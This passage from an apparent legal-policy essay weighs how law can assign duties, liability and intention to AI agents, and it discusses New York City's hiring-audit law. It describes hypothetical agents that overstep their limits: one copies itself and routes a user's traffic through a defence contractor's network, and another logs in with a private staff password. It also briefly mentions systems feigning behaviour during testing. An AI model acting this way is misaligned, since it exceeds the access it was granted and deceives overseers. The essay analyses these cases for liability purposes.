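O'Keefe and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, would place legal duties on AI agents without giving them rights. They mainly propose that developers build agents that refuse to break a core set of laws, even when users ask them to. This has an advantage over a lawsuit because it takes effect before any harm happens.

An agent of this kind would need a way to determine what it knows, because many laws depend on what the actor knows. The booking agent, for example, would have to work out whether it "knew" that the travel company's password was private. A practical rule would treat it as knowing whatever was in the material it had read. Engineers could use this functional definition of knowledge without settling whether the agent understands anything.

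In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) go further and want the law to reward and penalise AI agents directly. They imagine a man who lets an AI assistant speed up his home internet. The assistant starts 17 copies of itself and consults agents from several other companies. Three months later, the FBI tells him that his network has been getting online through a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and none of the companies accepts that its agent made the decision. Suing a human works badly here because no human knew what was going on.

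Their solution is an "algorithmic corporation", which people would own and AI agents would run. It could hold property and be sued. AI agents need money and computing power to achieve their goals, so the risk of losing both would give the corporation a reason to obey the law.

Arbel and colleagues say they use words like "want" in "a purely behaviorist sense", in reply to the objection that they treat software as if it had ambitions and fears. They define an agent as something that behaves in complex ways that tend to bring about particular outcomes. If a fine makes an outcome harder to reach, an agent that is good at reaching it will avoid the fine, whether or not it feels anything.

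This reply is sound as far as deterrence goes, provided that agents respond to fines, which experiments would have to test. It doesn't justify blame, and Arbel and colleagues don't need it to. Their proposal is more vulnerable to Bryson, Diamantis and Grant's complaint. A firm could put its most dangerous agents in an algorithmic corporation with very little money. Its human owners could be held responsible for harm they could reasonably have prevented, but for other harm the victim would have a claim against a corporation with almost no money. Arbel and colleagues expect business partners to refuse to deal with such a corporation, but a pedestrian hit by its delivery van has no chance to refuse. Partly for that reason, they would make registration compulsory. The pedestrian would then know whom to sue, but she would also need the corporation to carry insurance or keep a minimum amount of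 capital.

### Judging people by objective standards

Ayres and Balkin (2024) think the law should stop looking for intentions in AI. They describe AI programs as agents that lack intentions but create risks for other people, and warn that a law that depends on intention might leave those who use such programs immune from liability. When an actor's intentions are missing or hard to find, courts can already presume that it intended the reasonable consequences of its actions, or ask whether it behaved reasonably. Ayres and Balkin would apply these standards to the people and companies that build and use AI, whose duty of care should not be reduced when they replace a human worker with a program.

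Under this approach, a court would ask what care a reasonable shipping company takes before it lets an agent email banks in its customers' names. It could look at the agent's instructions and permissions, and at whether anyone checked a sample of its messages, without having to decide what the agent believed.

Arbel and colleagues would answer that an agent sometimes does harm even though every human involved took reasonable care. Strict liability could cover those cases, but it would make careful companies pay too. A second difficulty is that a criminal law that ignored intention would punish swindlers and careless people alike. That is a good reason to keep intention as a requirement for serious crimes by people, but a weaker reason to keep it in a rule about who compensates a bank.

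Gervais and Nay present Ayres and Balkin as an example of "metaphysical denial", the view that a machine without mental states cannot have intentions. The two sides are closer than that label suggests, because one of Ayres and Balkin's own methods is to presume an intention from conduct, and both pairs would have a court examine the design, the foreseeable risk and the company's safeguards. They would reach different results mainly where a legal rule requires an actual lie or actual knowledge and no human lied or had that knowledge.

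### Regulating verbs instead of nouns

Casey and Lemley (2020), in *You Might Be a Robot*, doubt that there will ever be a good legal definition of a robot or of AI. The technology changes too fast, and a definition written for one thing ends up covering another. They advise regulating verbs, not nouns, which means forbidding harmful conduct whoever or whatever does it. If the law must separate robots from everything else, they would rather leave this to courts, case by case, or to regulators who can revise a definition quickly.

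Schuett reaches a similar conclusion about the term "AI", since no definition he examined met his criteria. He proposes that legislators instead name the sources of risk, such as a technique (reinforcement learning), a use (facial recognition) or a capability (acting on the physical world).

A rule that covers people and programs alike works well as a prohibition, such as a law against entering a computer without permission, provided its mental element doesn't exclude programs. It works less well for duties that apply before any harm, because a company has to know whether it must test its software, keep records or warn people. Illinois has both kinds of rule. Cunningham and Witt (2026) report that since January 2026 its human rights act has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required employers to give notice of AI. The prohibition depends little on how AI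 is defined, because discrimination was already unlawful. But to comply with the notice rule, an employer must first decide whether its software is AI.

### Putting a number on intention

If courts attribute intention by function, it would help to be able to measure it. *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to do so. It describes the agent's surroundings as a set of possible states, with the probability of moving from one to another after each action. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. For any event, such as a collision, a program calculates three probabilities: the highest any policy could produce, the lowest, and the one the agent's actual policy produces.

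agency = highest − lowest

intention quotient = (actual − lowest) ÷ (highest − lowest)

Suppose a car is approaching a pedestrian. From that point, the worst possible driving would have a 0.9 probability of hitting her, the best would have 0.1, and this car's software has 0.8. Agency is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the outcome depends heavily on what the car does. The quotient is (0.8 − 0.1) ÷ 0.8 = 0.875, so the car is behaving almost as if it were trying to hit her.

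For a series of moments, the researchers take a simple average of agency but weight each quotient by the agency at that moment, so moments when the car could do little count for less. If the car next slides on ice, with agency of 0.1 and a quotient of 0, the combined quotient is still 0.78, but average agency falls to 0.45. In their case study, the researchers drew conclusions only when average agency was at least 0.5. They then took a quotient of 0.75 or more as evidence of intentional behaviour, and 0.25 or less as evidence against it.

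The case study simulates a car that hits a pedestrian on a slippery road after a parked truck blocks its view. The quotient was 0.73, but agency was only 0.18, too low to support a conclusion. The researchers therefore varied how icy the road was, the truck and the pedestrian's caution. Across 21 scenarios, the quotient was about 0.84 and agency about 0.50, and they concluded there was evidence that the car intended to hit the pedestrian. A second car in the same situation scored 0.14. A third stayed at about 0.53 even after 100 scenarios, so that result was inconclusive.

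### What the quotient leaves out

Cano Córdoba and colleagues claim only "evidence of intentional behavior", because their method does not measure what the agent believes, which is a large omission for a lawyer. The formula takes its lowest probability from the best possible policy in a model that records where the pedestrian is, so a car that drives on as though the road were clear because its camera is faulty could score nearly as high as one aiming at her. Cano Córdoba (2025) adds in *Towards Responsible AI* that an agent acting at random might also look intentional by chance.

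The quotient also can't separate the highest grades of guilt. If a man burns down his warehouse with a 0.95 probability of killing the watchman inside, and he could have made the death certain or avoided it entirely, the quotient is 0.95 whether he wanted the watchman dead (purpose) or wanted only the insurance money (knowledge).

Someone must also decide which policies to compare. The researchers excluded cars that stop when no pedestrian is within 15 metres, which is reasonable, since any car could avoid accidents by never moving. But suppose that in the first example an expert for the manufacturer persuades a court to exclude emergency swerves, which raises the lowest probability from 0.1 to 0.7. Agency drops to 0.2 and the quotient to 0.5, and the evidence of intention disappears although the car hasn't changed. The result also depends on how the event is defined. The case study counts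 positions within five metres of the pedestrian as collisions, so it partly measures a tendency to get close.

Finally, the method needs an accurate model of everything relevant. The simulated crossing had about 120,000 states, and nobody has a comparable model of the web, where the booking agent works. An investigator could test that agent more simply by running it 100 times. The agent could always either use the password or leave it alone, so the highest probability of a login is 1, the lowest is 0, and the quotient is how often it logs in. If it logged in 60 times, the quotient would be about 0.6, and its maker could not call the login a rare accident.

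She could then add a notice to the page saying that the password was for the travel company's staff, and run the agent again. If it now logged in only five times, its behaviour would depend on whether it had permission, which is at least relevant to what it "knew" in the original case. If it still logged in 60 times, the notice would have made no difference. A court would find these results more useful than a single score, and they would also be good evidence of what the maker should have foreseen.

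### Scoring a whole system

Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, would measure a system's general tendency to act like an intentional being instead of its conduct on one occasion. Their Functional Intentionality Test gives a score from 0 to 4 for each of five traits:

| Trait | What an evaluator looks for |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Behaviour organised around a stable objective |
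| Foresight | Anticipating later consequences |
| Volition | Starting actions that nobody asked for |
| Temporal commitment | Continuing over time and after interruptions |
| Coherence | Steps and explanations that fit together |

The average puts the system at one of five levels, the highest of which starts at 3.6. Chiappetta and Mahari want human oversight to increase with the level. Designers could also lower a score deliberately, for example by limiting a system's memory. In their example, an imaginary program that drafts and revises contracts for a lawyer scores about 3.0, which is level 3, so they would have the lawyer approve important clauses.

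An average hides the differences that matter most in law. A system that scores 3 on everything averages 3.0, but so does one that scores 4 for purpose, volition and commitment, 3 for coherence and 0 for foresight. The second system would pursue its goal relentlessly without anticipating any of the damage, whereas the first would anticipate much of it. In a person, that is roughly the difference between carelessness and knowledge. Chiappetta and Mahari do suggest tailoring safeguards to the separate scores, which makes the average less useful.

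Chiappetta and Mahari call their test "a measurement proposal, not a validated benchmark". Nobody has yet shown that two evaluators would give the same system the same score. Chiappetta and Mahari also worry that systems might feign intention during testing. If a high score brought stricter oversight, though, companies would have a reason to make their systems look less purposeful than they are.

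Despite its vocabulary, this is a capability test, because a system can reach level 4 without understanding anything. That makes it usable in a law on oversight, but a court could not use it to determine whether the system intended a particular act.

### New York City's hiring law

If genuineness tests leave capable systems unregulated, a definition that ignores minds should work better. New York City adopted one in *Local Law 144 of 2021*. An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" to hire or promote people must have an independent auditor check it every year for bias by race and sex. The employer must also publish the results and tell applicants about the tool. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

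The definition, which *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) quotes, is very broad in the technology it covers: any process "derived from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics, or artificial intelligence" that produces a score, classification or recommendation. But it applies only if employers use the output to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making", which the city's rules interpret narrowly. Under those rules, an employer meets this condition only by relying on the output alone, giving it more weight than any other single factor, or letting it overrule conclusions reached in other ways, including by a human.

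This is a kind of supervision test, since it depends on how much of the decision people keep. *Null Compliance* (2024) points out that two employers can therefore use the same software and have different duties. Suppose both use a program that scores CVs. The first employer gives the score 50 per cent of the weight and gives the rest to a recruiter's own reading of the CV. The second gives the score 51 per cent. Only the second needs an audit, although an applicant with a low score may do equally badly at either.

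A recruiter who sees a score of 34 out of 100 before she opens a CV may sincerely believe that she judged the CV for herself. To find out whether the tool "substantially" assisted her, an inspector would have to know how much the score influenced her. Applying the definition therefore depends on knowing what the recruiter was thinking, even though the definition doesn't refer to the machine's mind.

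### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

For *Null Compliance*, 155 students checked the websites of 391 employers about five months after enforcement began and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) reports a similarly low 19 published audits in the law's first six months.

The count doesn't show that about 95 per cent of the employers broke the law, because an employer may have no audit on its website for several reasons. It may not use such a tool, or may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition. It may not have heard of the law, may still be looking for an auditor, or may have put the report where the students didn't find it. It may also have done the audit and not published the result. The law provides no formal way to challenge an employer's own view that it isn't covered. The researchers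 call this "null compliance" because an outsider can count the employers that comply but not those that don't.

An employer can be safer not publishing its audit. Auditors compare how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it passes 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, the ratio is 0.75, which is below the 0.8 that American regulators use as a rough warning sign of discrimination. The city's law doesn't forbid a ratio of 0.75, but publishing it could invite a discrimination suit. Nearly all the audits that the students found reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, or employers with worse results may not have published them.

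### The definition or the enforcement

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller's December 2025 report called the enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of the city's checks. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a technology vendor's blog post, reports that the city had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, whereas the state's auditors found at least 17.

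Both sets of officials applied the same definition, so it can't explain why one found 17 times as many problems as the other. The city was bad at finding them. The gap is strong evidence of weak enforcement, and anyone who cites New York as proof that employers escape the law through its definition has to account for it.

The comptroller's figures don't rule out a problem with the definition either, because they don't show how many employers kept a tool outside the law by giving its score slightly less weight. The two failures also reinforce each other. An employer that decides it isn't covered sends no notice, so its applicants don't know that software screened them and don't know to complain. The city relied on complaints and received two in two years. According to a comptroller's newsletter reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the city had particular trouble finding violations where employers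 had disclosed nothing.

A test of genuine understanding would have been worse, since every employer could have said that its software understands nothing. But New York's experience is evidence against the claim that leaving mental states out of a definition is enough to keep companies from avoiding the law. Employers could still avoid it by involving a human, much as Tesla did with its drivers.

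The city council could cover every tool that scores or ranks applicants, however little weight anyone gives the score. This would include some tools that recruiters ignore, and the recruiters' employers would pay for pointless audits. A cheaper change would be to require any employer that uses such a tool and thinks it is exempt to file a short public statement explaining why. An inspector could then compare the statement with the software's settings and with how often recruiters had overridden the score.

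Neither change appears to be under way. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, so its checks should improve. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also orders a study of how these tools affect employees.
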